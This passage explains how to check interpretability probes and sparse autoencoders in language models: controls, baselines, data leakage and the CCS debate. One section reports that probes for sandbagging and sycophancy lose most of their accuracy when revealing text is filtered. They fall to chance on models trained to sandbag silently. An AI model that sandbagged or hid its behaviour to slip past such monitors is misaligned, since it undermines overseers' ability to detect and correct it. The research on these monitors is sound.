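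scikit-learn's default optimiser, also a version of LBFGS, doesn't use the random seed at all. If the accuracy changes from run to run on the same activations, the code is probably drawing a different training set or splitting the data differently.

A shortage of examples can lower accuracy a lot without any fault in the code. Suppose the average activations of correct and incorrect answers are a distance δ apart, and every one of D dimensions has independent noise with standard deviation 1. Difference-in-means estimates the direction from n examples, half in each class. Its estimate has an error of variance 4/n in every dimension, and these errors add up to 4D/n. The resulting accuracy is roughly

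Φ(δ² / (2√(δ² + 4D/n)))

With δ = 4 and D = 5,120, this gives an accuracy of 61% for 25 examples, 84% for 400 and 93% for 1,600. The limit with unlimited data is 98%. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so limited data should reduce their accuracy less. To check, the researcher can train on 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples and plot the accuracy. If the curve is still rising at 400, more data would probably help.

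### Unlucky runs of LAT

Zou and colleagues warn that a few runs of LAT may score far below their reported ten-trial means because the first principal component captures a superficial feature.

A mean doesn't show how much individual runs vary. Ten runs that average 86.3%, the figure for the 13B model on ARC-Easy, could be nine runs at 90% and one at 53%. In that case, a single repeat of the experiment would have a one-in-ten chance of getting 53% from working code. One such run therefore wouldn't prove there was a bug, but three in a row would be suspicious, since working code would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing them.

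The spread on TruthfulQA suggests that most of the variation comes from the choice of training examples. When Zou and colleagues drew new random samples from ARC-Challenge for each of 15 trials, the standard deviation was between 3.6 and 4.6 points, depending on model size. When they trained on a fixed set of five or six questions, it was between 0.3 and 1.9 points.

LAT can also fail if the code always subtracts the wrong answer's activation from the right one's. If correctness adds +a to right answers and −a to wrong ones along some direction, every difference contains the same 2a along it. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of its inputs, which removes the 2a. Only noise and irrelevant features remain, so the probe may do no better than chance. Reversing every second pair solves the problem, because the difference along that direction then alternates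 between +2a and −2a and has a large variance. Zou and colleagues include this alternation in their formula for behaviours such as honesty, where each pair consists of one honest and one dishonest version of the same text.

A low average can also come from runs in which the direction has the wrong sign. Reversing the direction turns a pairwise accuracy of 80% into 20%, which is easy to spot in one run but not in an average. If 30% of the runs have the wrong sign, the mean is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62%, which could be mistaken for the accuracy of a weak probe. The code has to set the sign from a few labelled examples, and for a mediocre direction the result will often be wrong. If a direction ranks the right answer above the wrong one 60% of the time, using five questions gives the wrong sign in 32% of cases, and using 25 gives it in 15%.

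Choosing the layer from the same few questions adds to the risk. With six questions, a useless layer has a 1/32 chance of a perfect score after the code picks the better sign. Ten such layers have a 27% chance of producing at least one perfect score, if we treat them as independent. Many programs break ties by taking the first maximum, so the code would choose a useless early layer over a good middle layer if both scored perfectly. Printing the score for every run and every layer, instead of the final mean, makes these faults easy to see.

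### Accuracies well below 50%

A probe that has learned nothing should score about 50% on a balanced two-class test, but some probes scored much lower on held-out statements in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024). The post is about whether a probe can read the XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. Marks had retrained the low-scoring probes after shuffling the weights within each of Llama-2-13B's parameter matrices as a negative control. Commenters asked how scores below 50% were possible. One called experiments with accuracies far below 50% "sketchy" and quickly ran a separate experiment on artificial data.

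Marks had used about 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones, training on a random 80% of each and testing on the rest. The explanation was that the training and test sets weren't independent. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If the training set happens to contain more of the true ones, the test set must contain more of the false ones. A probe that learns to associate India with truth will then do worse than chance on the test set.

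The original *cities* dataset is an extreme example because it has one true and one false statement about each city. Suppose a probe can use only the city's name. For about 80% of the test statements, the other statement about the same city is in the training set with the opposite label, so a probe that has memorised the names gets the test statement wrong. On the other 20%, it performs at chance. Its expected accuracy is 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 50% = 10%, even though the code has no bug in the usual sense. Adding the negated statements weakens the effect, since each city then has four statements and one of the other three shares the test statement's label.

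One commenter suggested drawing both the training and test sets from the full data with replacement. This breaks the dependence but lets the same statement appear in both sets, which can inflate the accuracy. Marks instead reran the experiment on 10,000 randomly generated texts to check that accuracies far below 50% don't occur with a larger dataset. The larger size may matter less than the fact that the new texts don't come in related groups with opposing labels. A simpler fix for the city data is to put all the statements about a city on the same side of the split.

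Training accuracy helps tell these cases apart. A reversed sign makes a probe score below 50% on the training set as well. Related statements on both sides of the split lower only the test accuracy, while training accuracy stays high, often at 100%.

### A method that looked broken

In the February 2024 comparison of eight probe methods, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) did badly, and the author suspected a bug. LDA is a form of difference-in-means that gives less weight to highly variable directions. The comparison ranked methods mainly by how well their probes worked on datasets they hadn't been trained on. When the author looked at results on the training dataset separately, LDA did better than simple difference-in-means there, but worse on the other datasets. Marks and Tegmark had found the same pattern.

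An example with two directions shows how this can happen. In the training dataset, correct and incorrect answers are 2 apart along the first direction, which has a standard deviation of 1. Along the second they are only 0.5 apart, but the standard deviation is 0.1. LDA divides each gap by the variance, which gives weights of 2 and 50. Difference-in-means uses the gaps themselves, 2 and 0.5. Now suppose that in another dataset the second direction has nothing to do with correctness and has a standard deviation of 1:

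| Method | Same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 99.6% | 51.6% |
| Difference-in-means | 85.6% | 83.4% |

LDA makes the best use of the second direction in the training dataset, and that is exactly why it fails on the other one.

The author also argued that a bug was unlikely because the code simply calls scikit-learn. This is weaker evidence than the high accuracy on LDA's own dataset, since a researcher can pass the wrong data to a correct library, whereas a serious fault in the fitting should have lowered that accuracy too. When a method scores badly on new data, a researcher should first test it on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on.

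### Thresholds and the number of options

A bad threshold lowers accuracy but not AUROC, so low accuracy with a high AUROC suggests a bad threshold. A threshold can become wrong, for example, when a change of prompt raises every score in the test set.

The February 2024 comparison mostly avoided thresholds by checking whether the correct answer to a question scored higher than an incorrect one. On datasets with more than two options, it used one correct and one incorrect answer per question, so chance is 50% and the accuracies look much better than they would on the full set of options.

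To convert one into the other, suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers have bell curves of the same width, with centers d standard deviations apart. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the right answer beats one wrong answer with probability Φ(d/√2). A pairwise accuracy of 80% therefore means d = 1.19. With four options, the right answer has to beat three wrong ones. If its score is z above its own average, it beats each of them with probability Φ(z + d), so the accuracy is

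∫ φ(z) Φ(z + d)³ dz

where φ is the bell curve itself. For d = 1.19, this comes to 61%. Multiplying 0.8 by itself three times would give 51%, which is too low because the three comparisons share the same right answer. If it has an unusually high score, it tends to win all three.

| Pairwise accuracy | Accuracy on four options |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 47% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 94% | 86% |

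A researcher who gets 61% on ARC-Easy with four options may therefore have the same probe as someone who reports 80% on pairs. Going by the table, the 80% target for ARC-Easy is also less demanding when it is measured on pairs. Zou and colleagues' 86.3% seems to refer to the full set of options, since they compare it with few-shot accuracy. That would correspond to about 94% on pairs, so a pairwise target of 80% would be 14 points below the published result rather than six, and code with a substantial fault could still meet it.

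Wrong labels in the test set limit how high a probe can score on any of these measures. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. The models may be wrong about some of these, and the dataset's creators had found that native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels. But even if only 13% are wrong, a probe that judged every sentence correctly would score 87%.

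### When the low figure belongs to the baseline

Researchers usually look for faults when their own method scores badly, but they can mistake a low score for a discovery when it comes from the baseline, the method they are comparing theirs with.

Kantamneni and colleagues studied a case of this when they tested whether probes work better on the output of a sparse autoencoder than on the model's activations. That output is a long list of numbers, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Their probes on this output used only the numbers that differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations and tuned each on validation data. The main experiments used 113 datasets and Gemma 2 9B.

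Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoder probes on one dataset. Their probes used the maximum of each autoencoder feature over all the tokens in the prompt, and their baseline did the same with each component of the raw activations. But a single raw component is unlikely to represent anything in particular, so its maximum is of little use to a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this baseline and found that it worked poorly.

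Sparse autoencoder probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of the datasets when both read only the last token. When the sparse autoencoder probes took the maximum over all tokens and the baseline still read only the last one, they won on 19.6%. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the baseline access to all the tokens through an attention probe, and used validation data to choose between the last-token and all-token versions of each kind of probe. The sparse autoencoder probes then won on 8.7%. More than half of the apparent gain came from comparing a probe that read the whole prompt with one that read a single token.

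Adding sparse autoencoder probes to the available methods didn't help on average either. With plenty of balanced training data, they had the best validation scores on 14 of the 113 datasets, but choosing them there slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that more work on these probes might change the result, and ask researchers to put as much effort into the baselines.

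The optimiser alone can have a similar effect. EleutherAI's eight-part attention probes beat averaging probes on most MOSAIC datasets when the averaging probes were trained with LBFGS, and on all of them when AdamW was used instead.

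## Could a probe pass for the wrong reason?

A probe that scores 85% on ARC-Easy clears the 80% target, but faulty code can sometimes clear it too. The more often that happens, the weaker a pass is as evidence that the code is sound. Suppose that 30% of new pipelines contain a serious fault, that sound pipelines pass the check 95% of the time, and that faulty ones pass 40% of the time (the numbers are invented). Out of 1,000 pipelines, 700 are sound and 665 of them pass. The other 300 are faulty and 120 of them pass. So 785 pipelines pass and 120 of those are faulty, which means that a pass only lowers the chance of a serious fault from 30% to about 15%.

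A failure is more informative than a pass. Of the 215 pipelines that fail, 180 are faulty and 35 are sound, so a pipeline that fails has an 84% chance of being faulty.

Running a second easy task may not help much. If the two results were independent, passing both would reduce the risk to 7%. But a fault mild enough to get past ARC-Easy will often get past other easy questions too. If all 120 faulty pipelines that passed the first task also pass the second, the risk stays at about 16%. A check that catches a larger share of faulty pipelines helps more. If only 10% of them passed instead of 40%, the risk after a single pass would be 4%.

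A fault can pass because it does little damage, like the mistake with assistant messages that barely changed the pooling results, or because it raises the score. A positive control sets a minimum score but no maximum, so a pipeline that leaks the answers into the activations will pass more reliably than a sound one. Even without a bug, a probe can reach the target by picking up on wording that happens to correlate with the right answers. Negative controls are meant to catch such leaks and shortcuts.

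### Labels that mean nothing

Shuffling the training labels keeps the share of each label the same but breaks the labels' connection to the activations. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels still beats chance, its score comes from the procedure rather than the property.

When a probe passes for the wrong reason, a common cause is that the layer was chosen by its accuracy on the test set. With 100 test questions, the best of 40 useless layers would score about 61% on average if their errors were independent. Repeating the shuffle 20 times and averaging the results would reveal the excess over chance.

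Suppose a bug writes the label into the prompt. Shuffling the labels reveals this leak only if the researcher shuffles all of them before the code builds the prompts. The prompts then contain the shuffled labels, and the probe scores close to 100% even though those labels are random. If the researcher waits until after extracting the activations, the prompts still contain the old labels, so the probe scores 50% and the leak goes unnoticed.

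Shuffling the labels also misses duplicates. When a test question appears in the training set too, the probe can memorise its answer. After shuffling, the two copies have unrelated labels, so memorising doesn't help and accuracy falls to 50%, as it would if there were no duplicates. Searching the two sets for matching text is a better test.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, from 2019, use random labels that a probe can learn by memorising words. In their part-of-speech task, each word receives a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "bank" might always be tagged as an adverb. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 95% on real parts of speech and 90% on random tags, and another scores 94% and 65%. The first probe's selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 29 for the second. Because the first probe can memorise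 random tags so well, it may have memorised the real ones too, so its 95% is weaker evidence that the activations encode grammar.

To use this method with truth probes, the random labels have to belong to something that recurs in both the training and test sets. If every statement gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises in training applies to the test statements, so control accuracy is 50% for any probe and selectivity is just accuracy minus 50. In *cities*, for example, the researcher could give each country a random label, such as 1 for China, and measure how well the probe learns these labels.

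Neither kind of meaningless label can rule out that the probe relies on a shortcut in the text. For example, correct answers may tend to be longer than wrong ones. Shuffling the labels removes their link to length along with every other pattern, so the control probe's accuracy falls to chance even if the real probe is measuring length.

### What the words alone give away

To find shortcuts in the text, a researcher can train a classifier on the text alone, without using the model. The classifier usually uses TF-IDF features, which record how often each word or short string of characters occurs in a text and give less weight to those found in many texts. Only the amount by which the probe's accuracy exceeds this classifier's is evidence that the model contributes anything beyond the words.

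*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this floor for four sets of sentence pairs. The probes used activations from OLMo-2 1B, averaged over each sentence. OLMo-2 1B is an open language model with saved copies from throughout its early training.

| What differs within a pair | Word-frequency floor | Step at which the probe reaches 70% | Probe at step 36,000 |
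|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| A positive or negative adjective | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| A mild word that changes the moral meaning | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical correctness | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

(Probe accuracies are averages over the model's 16 layers.)

A pair in the first set might contrast "She betrayed the woman" with "She greeted the woman". The probe's 96% is well above 50%, but only ten points above what word frequencies achieve. The order of the rows also follows the floors exactly. The moral sentences may be easier to tell apart by their words, but someone who saw only the probe accuracies might conclude that the model learns morality before grammar. Reblitz-Richardson draws the same distinction and doesn't treat the order as evidence of deeper moral understanding.

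The third set has pairs like "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of the set's four types of pair and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of its swapped words with the other three. On the finished model, the probe's accuracy averaged 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for a word-frequency classifier, so the probe can't be relying on the particular words it saw in training.

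The probe might still be relying on the general pleasantness of the words. A word-frequency classifier treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, but a language model's embeddings tend to place words with similar connotations near each other. A probe that learned to separate "protect" from "humiliate" could therefore separate "safe" from "hurt" without combining any words into a moral judgement. Pairs such as "hungry" and "wealthy" don't fit this explanation well. Accuracy on the standard test within this set also peaked in the middle layers, which suggests that the model does combine the words. A more direct control would be to train the same probe on the averaged embeddings, before any layer has processed them. If that probe also scored 80%, pleasantness could explain most of the result.

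An easy task is less likely to expose broken code if its floor, the accuracy achievable from word frequencies alone, is high. A probe can often still detect which words are present when the code has a bug, such as reading the wrong layer, so broken code can pass a task with a high floor. The *cities* statements are a good choice because Marks and Tegmark balanced the cities and countries so that single words wouldn't give away the answer. The researcher would have to measure the floor for ARC-Easy, which takes minutes because it doesn't involve running a language model.

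### Scores at the ceiling

In the first row of the table, the probe's accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and hardly moved for the remaining 32,000 steps, so it could no longer show whether the model's representation was changing. A check on code has the same problem when correct and slightly damaged pipelines both score above 99%.

Reblitz-Richardson's solution is to add random noise to the test activations and find the level at which accuracy drops below 60%. Adding noise might also make faults in code easier to detect. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a fault that moved the centers a fifth closer together lowered accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.2%. If the researcher adds noise three times as large as the original spread, the same fault lowers accuracy from 82.9% to 77.6%, a drop of more than five points. But this works only for faults that weaken the signal. If a fault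 adds noise of its own, the researcher's larger noise hides it.

Noise has to be scaled to the size of the activations. In OLMo-2 1B, late layers have activations about eight times as large as early ones, so a fixed amount of noise disturbs them much less. Late layers seemed 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones, but the ratio fell to about 2 when Reblitz-Richardson corrected for size. Most of the apparent change after step 4,000 also disappeared, which weakens the paper's claim that the noise level shows what accuracy does not.

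One result survived the correction. Probe accuracy was nearly the same, between 74% and 75%, after the model was trained further on each of three collections of text. But the probe tolerated less noise after training on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong" (1.37 in corrected units) than after training on stories (1.75) or on other text (1.87). The 95% interval for the difference between the moral statements and the stories ran from 0.01 to 0.91, so this difference is barely distinguishable from zero.

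### Three controls on one set of probes

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran several negative controls together in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They had five language models read short stories in which something goes wrong, then judge how responsible or blameworthy each person is. They trained probes at every layer of each model to predict five facts about the person being judged, such as whether that person acted deliberately or could have foreseen the outcome. For the stories they built from templates, they tested each probe on a type of scenario absent from its training data, so that it could not succeed by recognising a familiar setting.

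The best probes, for intention and obligation, approached 90% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Yu and colleagues compared the probes with three controls:

- *Shuffled labels.* These stayed near 50% in all five models, so class balance and the fitting procedure don't explain the results.
- *Random projection.* Here a random matrix compresses each activation to 64 numbers before the probe sees it. The full probes generally did better.
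- *Text only.* A classifier used TF-IDF features of the story, based on strings of three to five characters. The probes beat it at most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but the comparison was less favourable for the two smallest models.

A probe trained on a random projection should score above 50%, because the projection keeps part of the real activation. Suppose the noise were equally large in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions. Compressing to 64 dimensions would keep on average 1/64 of the squared distance between the classes, so the distance would shrink to about an eighth, and a probe with 98% accuracy would fall to about 60%. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the fall could be much smaller. If the compressed probe did as well as the full one, almost any coarse summary of the activations would reveal the property, as it might for the topic of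 a text. The control therefore tests whether the probe's accuracy depends on detail that the projection loses. Yu and colleagues rightly call it a comparison with compressed data rather than a chance baseline.

The text-only control is easier to beat than it sounds, because its classifier is given the story but not the question, which names the person to judge. In one story, a general orders a strike without knowing that workers are in the building, while a platoon leader and a soldier do know. The classifier gets identical text for all three people, so it gives the same answer about each and must get at least one wrong. Adding the question to its input would make the baseline fairer.

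The classifier also isn't given the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, whereas the main probes read the activation after that reasoning. If the reasoning contains "the soldier knew about the workers", a probe could pick that up. Yu and colleagues have good evidence that this isn't the main source of their results. Probes on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, averaged 73.8%, compared with 71.1% at the later position.

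### When the giveaway is removed

A researcher can also remove the revealing parts of the text and see how the probe's performance changes. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports such an experiment on sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Filtering out the revealing text, which included system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

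The same paper describes tests on models trained to show a behaviour without ever putting it into words. For bias, the AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

These drops don't prove that the probes only matched words. The filtered tokens might be the ones where the model most clearly represents what it is about to do, and the specially trained models might represent the behaviour along a different direction. But either explanation would still be a problem for using a probe to detect behaviour that the model doesn't disclose. An AUROC of 0.89 on transcripts where the model is told to sandbag, or where its output states that it is sandbagging, doesn't show that the probe can do this.

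A probe can pass by exploiting how researchers assembled the dataset. In Apollo's sandbagging data, the source of the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.946. A probe trained on these replies could reach that figure by learning to label replies about hazardous knowledge as deceptive, and neither shuffled labels nor a held-out test set would reveal the problem.

Apollo's own probe is less likely to have learned the rule, because its training facts weren't about hazardous subjects. Its direction might still happen to respond to dangerous content. To check, the researcher can calculate a separate AUROC for each source of questions. But there are only 21 deceptive replies to ordinary questions. With those and several hundred honest replies, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, so the true value could easily be 0.70 or 0.90. Collecting more replies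 of the rare kinds would help more than further analysis of the existing ones.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small volumes of tissue without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% significance threshold, testing 1,000 volumes of pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

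*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. Published studies have found that many methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and maps of which inputs matter, return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Finding an explanation in a trained network therefore isn't sufficient evidence that the network works that way. Researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a network that lacks the mechanism in question.

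The paper's own example is a randomised copy of BERT, a language model from 2018, which processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe scored above chance. A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. Cases are harder when a probe scores far above chance but no higher than it would on a random network.

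For these, the paper proposes training the same probe on B randomised copies of the model. If k copies score at least as high as the trained model, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is barely significant at the 5% level. If three of 100 copies match the trained model, p = 4/101 = 0.040.

The paper applies the test to three tasks, each with 100 randomised copies. In the first, probes use BERT's averaged activations to predict whether film reviews are positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model do much better than guessing, but their accuracy isn't statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Training may still have helped, since the trained model's advantage grows in the later layers. A larger experiment might confirm that advantage.

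The second task is to identify each word's part of speech. Only BERT's middle layers do significantly better than the random copies, and they beat the copies by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

The third uses Pythia-160m, a small language model, and has the probe predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The random copies keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers after them. R², the share of the variation in location that the probe explains, is already about 0.45 at the embeddings, so much of the geographic information is present before any layer acts. Random layers lower it to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers do better, and in the last few the difference is far too large to be chance.

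The third task shows that the choice of what to randomise matters. Randomising only the layers above trained embeddings tests whether those layers add anything, while randomising everything tests whether training as a whole does, including what the embeddings learned. The paper also suggests random rotations of the activations, but these are little use for a linear probe on stored activations. The probe can rotate its weights to match, and with the usual penalty on squared weights its accuracy doesn't change.

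### Does a good score on a random network matter?

One objection to this test is that a probe can read parts of speech even from a random network. A word's identity largely determines its part of speech, and a random layer, much like a random projection, scrambles its input but keeps most of the information in it. The trained network may still represent parts of speech clearly at every layer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this objection and warns against concluding that the other BERT layers lack such information. It replies that the test should be of the difference between the trained and random networks. A probe can beat guessing by using what the model computed or what was already in the words, and comparison with the random network separates the two. The control is irrelevant if the claim is only that the information is present, but to show that the model has learned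 to represent parts of speech, the probe has to do better on the trained network than on the random one.

The reply seems right, but the difference in accuracy between the trained and random networks can understate what a model has learned. If the random network scores 95%, the trained one can score at most five points higher. A trained model may also discard details that a random one keeps, such as the exact spelling of a word, and so score lower on a task that depends on them. This comparison works best on tasks where the label can't be predicted from the words alone, such as the balanced *cities* statements.

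Random networks are also useful for checking code, where the objection doesn't apply. A loading error can leave some of the model's weights at their random starting values. A probe on a fully randomised copy shows roughly what accuracy to expect if none of the weights load. If the trained model scores 86% on the easy task and the random copy scores 84%, the task can hardly detect the bug. If the random copy scores 52%, a score of 86% nearly rules out a complete failure to load the weights.

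### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need negative controls even more than probes do, because nobody knows which features they should find. The encoder determines which features are active for a given activation. The decoder has a direction for each feature and rebuilds the activation by adding together the directions of the active features. Researchers judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it rebuilds activations, whether people or language models can describe its features, and whether a single feature can predict a concept.

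Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed random. One had a frozen random decoder, another had a frozen random encoder, and a "soft-frozen" version could move each decoder direction only a limited distance from its random start. On Gemma 2 2B, the best of these came close to ordinary autoencoders:

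| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Interpretability here measures how accurately a language model predicts which texts activate a feature, given a description of that feature. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a probe that uses only the feature whose average activation differs most between two classes. Causal editing measures whether swapping features changes one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

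The strongest "random" baseline is only partly random. This baseline, the soft-frozen autoencoder, can still learn a good deal in training. Its encoder trains freely, and its directions can move as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Within that limit, a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to its starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

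The fully frozen versions do worse on most measures. Reconstruction falls to about 0.6 and causal editing to between 0.57 and 0.63. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features have an interpretability score above 0.7.

Sparse probing is the exception. In one configuration, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained autoencoder, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck. The test uses only the best of 73,728 features, so a good score is weak evidence about the rest.

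Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the sparse autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best design recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. They present these results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

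Some of the differences between these scores may be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, then used the spread to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The threshold for sparse probing with one feature was 0.035, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be noise if each score came from a single run. The threshold for interpretability was 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real. These thresholds come from a different autoencoder and may not carry over exactly, but they suggest that training makes features somewhat more interpretable.

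Two other measures in the audit failed a more basic test, which was to score trained autoencoders above untrained ones. Both track what happens to a probe when the researcher removes the features most relevant to it. With 500 features removed, both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained.

Chanin found that the most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of the usual five. With one feature, it can detect differences as small as 0.004. Repeating the comparison with frozen autoencoders on those datasets would show whether the 0.03 advantage in sparse probing is real.

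## Does reproducing a number confirm what it was said to show?

A probe can match a published accuracy and beat every negative control even when the paper's explanation for that accuracy is wrong. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is a good example because many people have re-examined it. Others have also obtained high accuracies with it, and most of the argument has been about whether it finds knowledge stored in a language model.

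### The loss and the claim

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model knows without relying on its answers or on human labels. Their method, CCS, starts from the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right answers to a clear question. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in whether they end with "Yes" or "No". It takes an activation from each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. Without this normalisation, the probe could simply detect which word came last.

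A linear probe then gives the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. For each pair, the loss is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, pushes one of the two probabilities toward zero. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Always outputting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, and the best constant output, 0.4, gives 0.20.

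To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in this example. The loss doesn't determine whether a high average means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher test accuracy. They compared CCS with prompting the model directly, with a version of PCA (principal component analysis), and with logistic regression, which uses labels and serves as a ceiling:

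| Method | Mean accuracy | Spread across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Prompting, adjusted so that half the answers are "yes" | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression | 83.7 | 2.4 |

(Percentages, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The spread is a standard deviation.)

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. For UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, these prompts lowered the accuracy of adjusted prompting from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS, the paper's probing method, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations still seemed to encode correct answers that it had stopped giving. However, according to a footnote, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's behaviour,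 so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers.

Burns and colleagues argued that CCS can find knowledge because few other features in a model satisfy these consistency properties. Their own PCA result is a reason to doubt that explanation, because PCA has no consistency term and comes within 1.1 points of CCS. Like LAT, PCA uses the first principal component of the differences between paired activations.

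The two methods have more in common than this suggests. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the scores of a pair's two activations along some direction. After normalisation, both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻]

PCA would favour any feature whose two scores in a contrast pair are far from zero and have opposite signs, which is roughly what the confidence and consistency terms select for. The high accuracy may therefore have more to do with the contrast pairs than with anything special about knowledge.

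### What Roger reproduced

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger reran the CCS experiments with a modified version of the original code, after finding major bugs in the released versions. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, an ordinary language model, and kept only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. CCS did well, and one probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes for each, so CCS wasn't learning something different for every dataset.

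Roger then measured some things that the original paper hadn't, starting with the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights. On some easy datasets they averaged 75%, again with the better sign. Choosing the sign can't explain this by itself, since it would raise pure guessing on 400 test questions only to about 52%.

Random probes can do this well when correctness has a very large effect on the activations. Suppose the difference between a pair's activations is +a along one direction when the answer is "yes" and −a when it is "no". Suppose too that random noise, spread over many other dimensions, has a total size of S. A random direction picks up a little of both, and its average accuracy is

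1/2 + arctan(a/S)/π

which is 75% when a = S. On such a dataset, correctness would account for about half of all the variation. A method that reaches 95% there has found a good direction, but it hasn't had to search very hard.

Next, Roger looked for other directions that worked. He ran CCS, required the next probe to be perpendicular to the first, and repeated this until he had 20 probes. Average accuracy fell only slightly. Removing the first CCS direction from UnifiedQA's activations lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. But when he removed the difference between the average activations of true and false texts, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%.

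Both results can hold at once, as a small example shows. Suppose each activation has two numbers, both equal to +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, plus independent noise. Either number alone makes a good probe, so two perpendicular directions work. The difference between the class averages lies along the diagonal. Removing that direction leaves only the difference between the two numbers, which is just noise because the shared +1 or −1 cancels.

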